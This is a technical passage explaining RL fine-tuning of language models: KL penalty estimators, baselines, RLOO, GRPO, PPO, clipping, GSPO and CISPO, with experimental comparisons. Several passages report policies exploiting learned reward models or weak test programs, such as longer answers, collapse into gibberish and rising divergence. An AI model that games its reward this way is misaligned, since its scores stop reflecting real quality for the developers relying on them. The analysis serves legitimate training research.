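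They also show that k3 in the loss gives the gradient of a different quantity, KL(π_ref ‖ π), in which the two policies have changed places. In the example that gradient is 0.200, which is not far off. The difference grows as the policies move apart. The correct penalty multiplies ∇log π by the log ratio, while k3 in the loss multiplies it by 1 − u:

| Change in a token's probability | Correct multiplier | Multiplier with k3 in the loss |
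|---|---|---|
| 100 times higher | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Twice as high | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Half as high | −0.69 | −1.0 |
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | −99 |

Kezhao Liu and colleagues point out that k3 in the loss barely restrains tokens that have become much more likely, and that it can cause explosive updates when the policy samples a token it has made very rare.

The reversed divergence also has a different optimum, which Tang and Munos derive as β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example of three completions with scores of 0, 1 and 3, the standard optimum at β = 0.1 gives the lowest-scoring completion a probability of less than one in a trillion, while the reversed penalty leaves it at 2%. Switching from one to the other at the same β therefore changes the target of training as well as the noise.

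Placing k3 in the reward causes a worse problem. Suppose A's probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02. Its k1 is −2.3, and subtracting this negative penalty gives A a bonus, which raises its probability again. But k3 is 6.7 for A and only 0.02 for B. Subtracting these penalties lowers A's reward much more than B's, so training pushes A's probability even further from its value under the reference policy.

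### Early tokens and later divergence

Tang and Munos identify a second error that arises because a completion is a sequence. Suppose a policy has learned to pad its lists with unusual items. The token that starts a list may be about as likely as before, but it leads to many tokens with high log ratios. A penalty in the loss usually counts only each token's own log ratio, so the first token receives almost no penalty. With the penalty in the reward, the program can count all the divergence that follows against the first token.

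How much these errors matter depends on how far the policy moves. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at similar divergences. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence, k3 in the loss made little progress. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence, and versions that counted later tokens reduced it faster.

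Applying k3 to a whole completion instead of token by token makes its exponential growth more dangerous. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied k3 this way to a diffusion language model, which fills in tokens in any order rather than left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, training stagnated with k3, collapsed with k1 and was stable with k2.

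### A direct comparison of four configurations

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set, using completions sampled from the current policy and values of β from 0.05 to 1. A program computed the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one, so the experiment involved no learned reward model.

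| Configuration | Gradient in the two-token example (correct: 0.235) | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | 0.235 | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in loss | 0 | Biased | Unstable |
| k3 in reward | 0.035 | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 in loss | 0.200 | Biased | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, the Llama model became unstable at three of the four values of β. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise caused this. Kezhao Liu and colleagues had found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training curves were almost the same with k1 in the loss as with no penalty. Zero expected gradient is consistent with both results, since noise that is harmless in one run can destabilize another. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed at least partly.

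k1 in the reward produced better models than the other stable configuration. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which the training had not covered. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%). The advantage appeared for both models in both areas, but Shah and colleagues say that their measurements of entropy and divergence do not explain it.

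Adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so the gradient is correct even with k3. In the table, k3's two terms, 0.035 and 0.200, add up to 0.235. In a shorter run, this version also did better than using k3 only in the loss.

The gradient results follow from the algebra, so they hold for any source of reward as long as the completions come from the current policy. When the completions come from an older version of the policy, all four configurations are biased. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reweight the estimates in that case. The training outcomes come from a test with an answer checker, so they don't establish how much harm a weaker or misdirected penalty would do when the score becomes unreliable far from the reference policy.

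### Setting beta

Ziegler and colleagues found that a fixed β did not fix the divergence. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a feedback controller adjust β after each batch:

e_t = clip((KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

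β_(t+1) = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

The first line computes the relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction. Suppose the target is 8 nats, as in one of their experiments. If the policy is at 12 nats, the error is 0.5, which is limited to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. If the policy is at 7.2 nats, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%. Even rising 2% at every step, β takes about 35 steps to double, so one noisy estimate has little effect.

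The controller has since become less common. According to Lambert, developers returned to a small constant β, and TRL, a widely used training library, deleted its version in a rewrite. Open-instruct, the training code of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), currently defaults to a constant β of 0.05, with the penalty applied in the loss. *REBEL* (2024) used the same value, with the penalty applied in the reward, when training with PPO and a learned reward model to summarise Reddit posts.

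The same coefficient does not give an equally strong penalty in the reward and in the loss, because many algorithms rescale rewards before each update. This rescales a penalty inside the reward along with the score, but leaves a penalty in the loss unchanged.

Some developers also periodically replace the reference policy with a copy of the current policy. In theory, k periods of full optimisation at penalty β lead to the same policy as a single period at β/k, because each period multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence and tests it with a learned reward model. The reward model's scores behaved as predicted, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets than with a lower β. The formula for the optimum cannot explain that difference, so the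 result must also depend on the path that training takes.

### Recipes without a penalty

In Shah and colleagues' mathematics experiments, smaller values of β gave better results, and on a code-reasoning task the best run had no penalty. Several large 2026 recipes also omit the penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and that Moonshot AI's recipe for Kimi K3 has neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Dropping the reference policy also saves memory and the computation needed to run it on every completion.

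Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained models to carry out tasks through a computer's command line, using test programs to supply the reward. Their 9-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark of such tasks rose from 49% to 66%, but runs often collapsed after about 300 updates. Lambert, a co-author, says that in the team's tests a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The team set β to zero and tried to stabilize training with higher numerical precision in the model's last layer, more completions per prompt and more reliable test environments. The model card, Ai2's *tmax 9b* (2026), also gives β as zero and reports that the released version comes from update 200 of 500, where the benchmark score was highest.

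Lambert's explanation is that long tasks with many tool calls have changed which kind of drift causes trouble. Some completions take so long that the policy changes before they are finished, and the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on it. The urgent problem is the distance between the policy being trained and the one that produced the samples, and newer recipes limit that distance directly. A reference penalty can still help with stale data. When Shah and colleagues trained on completions from policies 5 to 20 updates old, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss each stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

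This experience transfers only partly to learned rewards. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, since the model's scores may mean little for text unlike the completions it was trained on. A good test program has no such range, because it can check whether a file has the right contents however the policy produced it. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation and links this to the penalty's smaller role in training with them.

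Test programs can be wrong too, but they are easier to fix than a reward model, which a developer cannot read through and correct in the same way. An AI judge found that 76% of the original Tmax tasks had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution. The model scored 60% on the benchmark after training on the original tasks and 66% after training on versions that another model had repaired.

### RL's razor

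*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that even without the penalty, on-policy training tends to reach policies close to the starting model in KL divergence, among the many that do well on a new task. Supervised fine-tuning can end up much further away. The divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). When the ingredients of training were varied separately, learning from the policy's own completions accounted for the whole difference between the two methods. Lowering the probability of bad completions, which reinforcement learning also does, had no discernible effect.

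A simple case suggests why. Suppose two methods solve a problem equally well, and the starting model uses the first in 30% of its completions and the second in 0.1%. On-policy training will sample about 300 successes with the first method for each success with the second, so it mostly strengthens what the model already does. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of the second method would change the model much more.

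The tendency affects which solution the policy reaches when several earn similar rewards, but it does not limit how far the policy can move to earn a higher reward. Ziegler and colleagues' policy also learned from its own completions, yet it collapsed into gibberish without the penalty.

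## Turning scores into weight updates

Once each completion has a penalised reward, the program uses these rewards to update the policy's weights. A large policy has billions of weights, and the update depends on how much a small increase in each one would raise or lower the average reward. These slopes together form the gradient, written ∇. Reinforcement learning estimates it from the policy's own completions and their scores, with no information about how the reward model computed them.

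### The policy gradient

Take a single prompt, and let R(y) be the penalised reward of completion y. The average reward is a sum over all possible completions, J = Σ π(y) · R(y). The reward of a given completion counts as a fixed number, so only the probabilities respond to a change in the weights:

∇J = Σ R(y) · ∇π(y)

This sum has far too many terms to compute. Sampling cannot estimate it yet either, because sampling estimates averages, in which each term has a weight of π(y). The rule for differentiating a logarithm supplies that weight. Since ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), the gradient of the probability is π(y) · ∇log π(y), and so:

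∇J = Σ π(y) · R(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)]

Researchers call this the log-derivative trick. The program can now sample completions from the policy, multiply each one's ∇log π(y) by its reward, and average the results. ∇log π(y) is the direction to change the weights to make completion y more probable, and the reward scales that change. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the same kind of direction, but it uses answers from another source and doesn't weight them by reward. Ronald Williams published an algorithm based on this formula in 1992 and called it REINFORCE.

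No gradient has to pass through the reward model, because the policy's weights affect only how often the policy writes a given text, not how the reward model scores it. The reward could equally come from a test program or from a person typing in numbers. (The KL penalty inside R(y) does depend on the policy's weights, but the extra term this creates averages zero, as the previous section showed for k1.)

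The gradient does not have to pass through the sampling step either, because the formula differentiates only the token's probability, which changes smoothly with the weights. The sampled token is discrete, so a tiny change in a weight usually leaves it the same and occasionally swaps it for a different one, which provides no useful gradient.

### Why a baseline reduces noise

The estimate is right on average, but a single sample can be badly wrong. In the earlier example, the policy writes token A 40% of the time and token B 60% of the time, and z is the logit of A minus that of B. A small increase in z changes log π by 0.6 times that increase for A and by −0.4 times for B. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the true gradient of the average reward with respect to z is 0.48, so training should make A more likely.

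If the policy samples A, the estimate is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is much too large. If it samples B, the estimate is 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4, which makes B more likely even though B is the worse token. The direction is wrong simply because B's score is positive. Subtracting the average score, 1.8, from both scores fixes this:

| Scores used in the update | Estimate when the policy samples A | When it samples B | Average | Standard deviation |
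|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 1.80 | −0.40 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| 3 and 1, minus a baseline of 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 13 and 11 | 7.80 | −4.40 | 0.48 | 5.98 |

The average stays at 0.48 in every row. A baseline b changes the expected update by −b · E[∇log π(y)], which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the completion being scored. The baseline can depend on the prompt and, for a single token, on the tokens before it.

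The last row matters especially for learned rewards, because their zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the expected update but makes the noise more than five times as large. A baseline specific to each prompt removes this noise. The simplest baseline in common use, a moving average of all past rewards, removes only the part that all prompts share.

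The reward minus the baseline is the advantage. Algorithms for language models differ mainly in how they estimate it:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Scores of several completions to one prompt | One advantage per completion | None |
| GRPO | Scores of several completions to one prompt | One advantage per completion | None |
| PPO | Rewards, and a prediction before each token | One advantage per token | Value model, which trains alongside the policy |

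### Comparing completions to the same prompt

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several completions from the policy for each prompt. The baseline for each completion is the average score of the others. Leaving out the completion's own score keeps the baseline independent of that completion, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

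A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose that four completions to one prompt score 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 4.5. Their mean is 2.5 and their standard deviation is 1.27.

| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | Score minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.00 | −2.00 | −1.50 | −1.18 |
| 2.0 | 2.67 | −0.67 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| 2.5 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.57 |

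(These figures divide the squared deviations by four. Code that divides by three, as some does, gives GRPO advantages of −1.02, −0.34, 0 and 1.36.)

Every RLOO advantage is 4/3 of the score minus the group mean. To see why, let S be the sum of all G scores:

r_i − (S − r_i) / (G − 1) = (G · r_i − S) / (G − 1) = G / (G − 1) · (r_i − S / G)

The factor G / (G − 1) is 1.33 for groups of four and 1.07 for groups of sixteen. It is the same for every completion, so it acts like a higher learning rate. It could matter only by changing the balance with another term in the loss, such as a KL penalty. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a 2025 variant, subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Lambert points out that its advantages are therefore the same as RLOO's up to this factor. The full algorithms still differ in other ways, since GRPO normally clips its updates and puts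 the KL penalty in the loss.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the standard deviation differs between prompts. Suppose four completions to another prompt score 2.49, 2.50, 2.50 and 2.51. The best and worst differ by 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that people would prefer the best one 50.5% of the time. Yet GRPO gives these two completions advantages of 1.41 and −1.41, nearly as large as in the first example, while RLOO gives them 0.013 and −0.013. When scores are nearly equal, GRPO therefore gives differences that may be noise almost as much weight as much larger differences.

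When the scores in a group are close, GRPO divides their differences from the mean by a small standard deviation, so the weight on each unit of score can grow without limit. The advantage itself stays bounded, because the differences shrink along with the standard deviation. In a group of four, it cannot exceed 1.73. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, therefore overstate the problem when they warn that the advantage explodes. They also prove that GRPO's advantage estimate is biased, since each completion's own score affects the standard deviation that divides it. They propose dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, often a thousand completions or more, which barely depends on any one score. ScaleRL, a large study they cite, found this slightly better than GRPO's version in both efficiency and final performance.

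With checkable rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. If one of eight answers is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division triples the advantages. If four are correct, it is 0.5, so the division only doubles them. Dr. GRPO removes this bias, but Lambert notes a drawback, since a prompt with one success in eight may be the kind of hard problem the policy can learn most from.

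RLOO and GRPO share some weaknesses. They need several completions per prompt, which takes time, and with a small group the baseline is noisy. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the scores don't contribute to the update. This is common when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but rare with a learned reward model. Both methods also give the same advantage to every token in a completion.

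### Predicting the reward before each token

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) gets its baseline from a value model, which many papers call a critic. The value model takes the prompt and the completion so far, and predicts the total reward still to come. Its loss is the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. Because the value model makes a new prediction before every token, PPO can give each token its own advantage, even from a single completion.

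Let V_t be the prediction before token t, and r_t the reward for that token. In RLHF, r_t is just the token's KL penalty until the last token, which also receives the reward model's score. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) first measures how much each token changed the outlook:

δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

After the last token nothing remains to predict, so the next value is zero. GAE then works backwards from the end of the completion:

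A_t = δ_t + λ · A_(t+1)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count towards a token's advantage. Suppose that a three-token completion ends with a score of 3.0, that the predictions before its tokens were 2.0, 2.5 and 1.5, and that the KL penalties are zero:

| Token | Prediction before it | Change in outlook (δ) | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
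| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.5 |

With λ = 0, the second token gets an advantage of −1.0 because the prediction fell from 2.5 to 1.5 after it. This marks the token as a possible mistake, but the judgment relies entirely on the value model. If the prediction should not have fallen, training discourages a good token. With λ = 1, each advantage is the final score minus the prediction before that token. The prediction then serves only as a baseline, so errors in it add noise but no bias.

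Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for λ. The effect of λ compounds over the tokens, so in a completion of 100 tokens, the actual final score enters the first token's advantage with a weight of 0.95^99, or about 0.6%. The rest comes from the value model's predictions along the way, so a poor value model can make the advantage estimates very inaccurate.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO at four values of λ. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. They argue that noise is a smaller problem here than in games or robotics, because the policy starts from a capable language model that puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. If so, the reduction in noise is not worth the added bias.

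Errors in the reward model can also mislead the value model, which learns from the same scores. *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) examined the advantage of each token when rewards were noisy. In correct answers, high advantages were concentrated towards the end, which the paper links to a tendency to write ever longer answers. In incorrect answers, they often fell on irrelevant tokens.

The other drawback is the extra memory and computation that a value model needs.

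### One action or many

RLOO and PPO reflect two ways of describing the same task. In the completion-level view, the prompt is the situation and the whole completion is a single action. In the token-level view, the situation is the text so far and each token is an action. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the two views are equivalent when a program does not discount later rewards, because the score is the same either way and the expected KL penalties of the tokens add up to that of the completion. RLHF almost never uses discounting, since there is no good reason to give the first words of an answer less weight than the last. Lambert expects this may change for agents that take a series of real steps, such as running code and browsing the web.

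Although the objective is the same, the choice affects how training divides credit among the tokens. Suppose the completion that scored 4.5 was an excellent answer with one wrong date. RLOO gives all its tokens an advantage of 2.67, so the update makes the wrong date more likely too. This misplaced credit is noise rather than bias. If the reward model penalizes the wrong date, answers containing it should score a little lower on average than similar answers with the right one, so the wrong date's probability will fall over enough samples. A good value model could speed this up, because its prediction would drop as soon as the wrong date appeared.

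The token-level view also reduces noise in a smaller way. A token cannot affect KL penalties from earlier in the completion, so PPO leaves those penalties out of that token's advantage. Shen and colleagues prove that leaving them out does not change the expected update. RLOO instead adds up the penalties for the whole completion and subtracts the total from the score.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF does not need the token-level view. Adding a given token to a text always has the same result, so there is no uncertain environment to model, and the reward model scores only finished completions. This is a reasonable argument for simplicity, but it does not remove the credit problem. An answer of several thousand tokens still gets a single score, which does not distinguish the useful steps from the rest.

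Giving all tokens the same advantage also means processing the whole completion in every update. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) found that on mathematics problems the chance of a correct final answer often settles well before the end of the completion. Their method picks a random cut-off for each completion and updates the policy only on the tokens before it. Tokens that are less likely to be kept get proportionally larger weights, so the expected update stays the same. The method matched the accuracy of strong alternatives and reduced the time per training step, excluding generation, by 33–45%.

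### Averaging over completions or tokens

A program also has to combine the losses of many tokens into one number, and the way it averages them affects which lengths the policy learns to favour. Suppose a batch has two good completions, each with an advantage of 1, and two bad ones, each with an advantage of −1. Each pair has one completion of 10 tokens and one of 40.

| Way of averaging | Weight of each token in a 10-token completion | Weight of each token in a 40-token completion |
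|---|---|---|
| Within each completion, then across the four | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Over all 100 tokens at once | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Sum over tokens divided by a fixed length of 50, then averaged across the four | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The standard version of GRPO averages over the tokens within each completion first. Each token of the short good answer then gets four times as strong a push upwards as each token of the long good one. Among the bad answers, each token of the long one gets only a quarter of the downward push that each token of the short one gets. The policy therefore learns to be brief when it is right and can drift towards longer answers when it is wrong, because extra length reduces the penalty on each token.

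DAPO, another 2025 variant of GRPO, averages the loss over all tokens in a batch. Each token then has equal weight, so a completion of 40 tokens has four times as much total influence as one of 10. This fits the policy gradient, in which the log probability of a completion is the sum over its tokens. Lambert notes that dividing by each completion's length is common practice but isn't part of the formal derivation. Averaging over all tokens also introduces a small distortion, because a token counts for less when it shares a batch with long completions. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a fixed number, such as the maximum length.

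These weights hold only if the program processes the batch all at once. Lambert warns that when it adds up gradients from several smaller batches before each update, the balance between short and long completions can even reverse.

### Head-to-head comparisons

PPO was the standard choice for RLHF until 2024, when Ahmadian and colleagues compared it with simpler methods. They used two public datasets, one of Reddit summaries and one of dialogues, with Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters. In each setting, all the reinforcement learning methods trained on the same learned reward model. GPT-4 then compared the results with reference answers from the datasets. The figures are win rates in per cent:

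| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four completions per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two completions per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The intermediate rows help show where the gains came from. Simplifying PPO to a token-level policy gradient, with λ = 1 and no clipping, added between 3 and 20 points. Treating the completion as a single action added at most 3 more. Using four completions per prompt for the baseline, instead of a moving average, added another 6 to 9. The results therefore support simplifying PPO and comparing several completions per prompt, but they are much weaker evidence on whether to treat tokens as separate actions.

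PPO may also have done unusually badly in these runs. Its answers in the Llama dialogue test averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the run went wrong and that better tuning might have fixed it. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on an AI judge and did not study overoptimisation.

A second comparison from the same year used a far larger model and found an even bigger gap. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), researchers at NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with a strong learned reward model. The starting model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests graded by an AI judge. PPO raised the score to 58.6, and REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline raised it to 85.0. Their main aim was to show the value of a new dataset, so the researchers had less reason than most to favour one algorithm. The REINFORCE model's answers were about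 19% longer than the PPO model's, and AI judges tend to rate long answers higher. But REINFORCE also scored 57.6 to PPO's 43.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that corrects for length. The researchers suspect that errors in PPO's value model explain the difference, though they did not test this directly.

More recent comparisons with learned rewards usually come from teams introducing a new method. Hu and colleagues, who introduced REINFORCE++, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 comparisons. On Arena Hard, GRPO scored 46.8, REINFORCE++ 46.7, ReMax 45.1 and RLOO 44.6. (ReMax's baseline is the score of the completion the policy writes when it always picks the most likely token.) The test did not include PPO. REINFORCE++ used one completion per prompt and a baseline taken from the whole batch, while GRPO and RLOO used four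 completions per prompt. Lacking a prompt-specific baseline did not visibly hurt REINFORCE++'s score, although reward zero points that differ between prompts should add noise. GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster during training, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model.

Methods that compare completions also perform similarly with checkable rewards. When Hwang and Kim trained a Qwen model on mathematics, it scored between 83.5% and 83.9% on a standard set of 500 problems whether they used GRPO, Dr. GRPO or RLOO.

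Zhu and colleagues give a reason not to abandon value models. They trained models for multi-turn, customer-style dialogues, using a learned reward model that made many errors. Both PPO and GRPO learned to write much longer answers and collapsed, finishing with average scores of 40% and 36%. A version of PPO whose value model had extra training terms to filter out noise finished at 84%. Zhu and colleagues developed this version and built the dataset they tested it on. But the result fits the explanation in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that the ordinary value model is PPO's weak point, and it suggests that improving the value model can work as well as removing it.

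PPO remains a weak baseline in 2026. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same two datasets that Ahmadian and colleagues used. PPO reached 57.3% on summaries and 45.5% on dialogue, behind DPO at 61.2% and 51.5%. On dialogue, PPO also did slightly worse than the supervised fine-tuned model, which reached 46.2%. The paper's own method scored highest on both datasets, but the test did not include RLOO or GRPO, which have largely replaced PPO.

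The choice of reward model can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) chose RLOO because of the earlier 70-billion-parameter comparison and used it to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three different reward models. The model scored 62.4 on Arena Hard before training and 69.8, 80.7 or 87.0 afterward, depending on the reward model.

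## Reusing samples: probability ratios, clipping and delayed data

A polichas to write a completion one token at a time, whereas the learning step can process all the tokens of a finished completion at once. Generation therefore tends to take up most of the training time, especially for reasoning models, whose answers can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens according to Lambert. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), a report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, states that making generation about 2.5 times faster made the whole training step about 1.5 times faster, which implies that generation had taken more than half of the step.

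Developers therefore use each batch of completions for several updates. Lambert says one to four updates is common, and *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports 16. The first update changes the policy, so from the second update onwards the completions come from an outdated version. The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's completions, so estimating it from older ones requires a correction.

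### Importance weighting

Let π_old be the policy that wrote the batch and π the current one. The probability ratio is ρ(y) = π(y) / π_old(y), and for any quantity f:

E_π[f(y)] = E_π_old[ρ(y) · f(y)]

This holds because π_old cancels in each term of the sum: π_old(y) · (π(y) / π_old(y)) · f(y) = π(y) · f(y). In the earlier two-token example, the policy wrote A (score 3) 40% of the time and B (score 1) 60%. If updates bring both to 50%, the average score becomes 2. Samples from the old policy give the same average if each A is weighted by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and each B by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83: 0.4 × 1.25 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.83 × 1 ≈ 2.

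The reference policy plays no part in this ratio. It stays frozen, while π_old changes with every new batch.

For a whole completion, the ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, which can become enormous. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable than before, the product is about 21,000. PPO and GRPO avoid this by weighting each token by its own ratio. This corrects for the change in the token's probability given the preceding text, but not for the change in the probability of that text. The approximation is good only while the current policy is close to the one that generated the samples. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the error that grows with roughly the square of the completion's length.

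### PPO's clipped objective

PPO discourages the policy from moving far from π_old. For each token, it maximises:

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

A is the token's advantage, and clip limits the ratio to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The table shows what happens when ε = 0.2:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
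| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the token's probability |
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises it |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | Lowers it |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers it |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved in the right direction and past the limit. Suppose the ratio is 1.3, meaning that earlier updates have made the token 30% more probable. If the advantage is +1, the smaller term is the constant 1.2, which doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −1, the smaller term is −1.3, which still depends on the weights, so PPO keeps pushing the token's probability down. In this case a bad token has become more probable, perhaps because of updates for other tokens.

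Where the gradient is not zero, it equals ρ · A · ∇log π, the ordinary policy gradient times the ratio. All ratios are 1 at the first update on each batch, so clipping has no effect on that update, and a program that makes only one update per batch can leave clipping out.

Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's ratio past 1.2, but updates for other tokens can still push it higher. Clipping also doesn't limit the downward push on a bad token whose ratio has risen, so at a ratio of 10 the push is ten times the usual size. By default, the training library verl adds a second limit that sets the gradient to zero once such a token's ratio passes 3.

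### Rare tokens, long answers and changing experts

A limit on ratios affects rare tokens much more than common ones. If the upper limit is 1.2, a good token that rises from a probability of 0.01 to 0.013 drops out of the update because its ratio is 1.3, although very little probability has moved. A token that starts above 0.83 can never reach the limit. MiniMax-M1 found that this blocked useful learning. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a turning point in reasoning, were rare in the base model. Their ratios rose quickly, so clipping removed them after the first of the 16 updates. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, helped less in this set-up.

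*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that long answers add a second problem, because token ratios introduce noise that accumulates over the completion and clipping makes it worse. The paper reports training runs that collapsed and did not recover even when resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Noise is a more convincing explanation than the paper's other one, that a weight based on a single sampled token cannot correct the distribution. Such a weight is still right on average, and a batch contains many tokens.

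The noise is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks (experts) and a router that activates only a few of them for each token. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, Zheng and colleagues found that a single update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same completion. A token's probability can then jump even though the weights have barely changed. They had earlier dealt with this by recording which experts were activated and reusing them when computing the ratios, which requires extra memory and communication.

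### GSPO: one ratio for the whole completion

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), the algorithm that Zheng and colleagues propose, replaces the token ratios with a single one:

s(y) = (π(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/|y|)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. The objective is PPO's, with s in place of ρ and one advantage for the whole completion. Clipping therefore keeps or drops entire completions, and all tokens in a completion get the same weight.

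Because averaging keeps s very close to 1, the clip range has to be tiny. Zheng and colleagues used 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. A good completion of 1,000 tokens can become about 1.5 times as probable before it reaches the upper limit. If just one of its tokens doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, s is 1.0007, which is over the limit, so the entire completion contributes nothing to the gradient.

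GSPO clipped a share of tokens about 100 times larger than GRPO did, but it learned faster on mathematics and programming tasks with checkable rewards. It also trained stably without replaying the router's choices, while GRPO needed this replay.

The importance weight in GSPO seems to contribute little. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weight, kept the clipping, and got almost the same learning curves on mathematics. A small effect is expected, because any weight inside the clip range differs from 1 by at most 0.04%. GSPO is better understood as a rule for discarding completions whose probability ratio has moved too far from 1. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that sharing one ratio across a completion makes the credit given to individual tokens less precise, and that the narrow clip range can slow learning.

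### CISPO: a limited weight for every token

Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), introduced with MiniMax-M1, keeps token ratios but clips the weight instead of the objective. For each token it maximises:

sg(clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)) · A · log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

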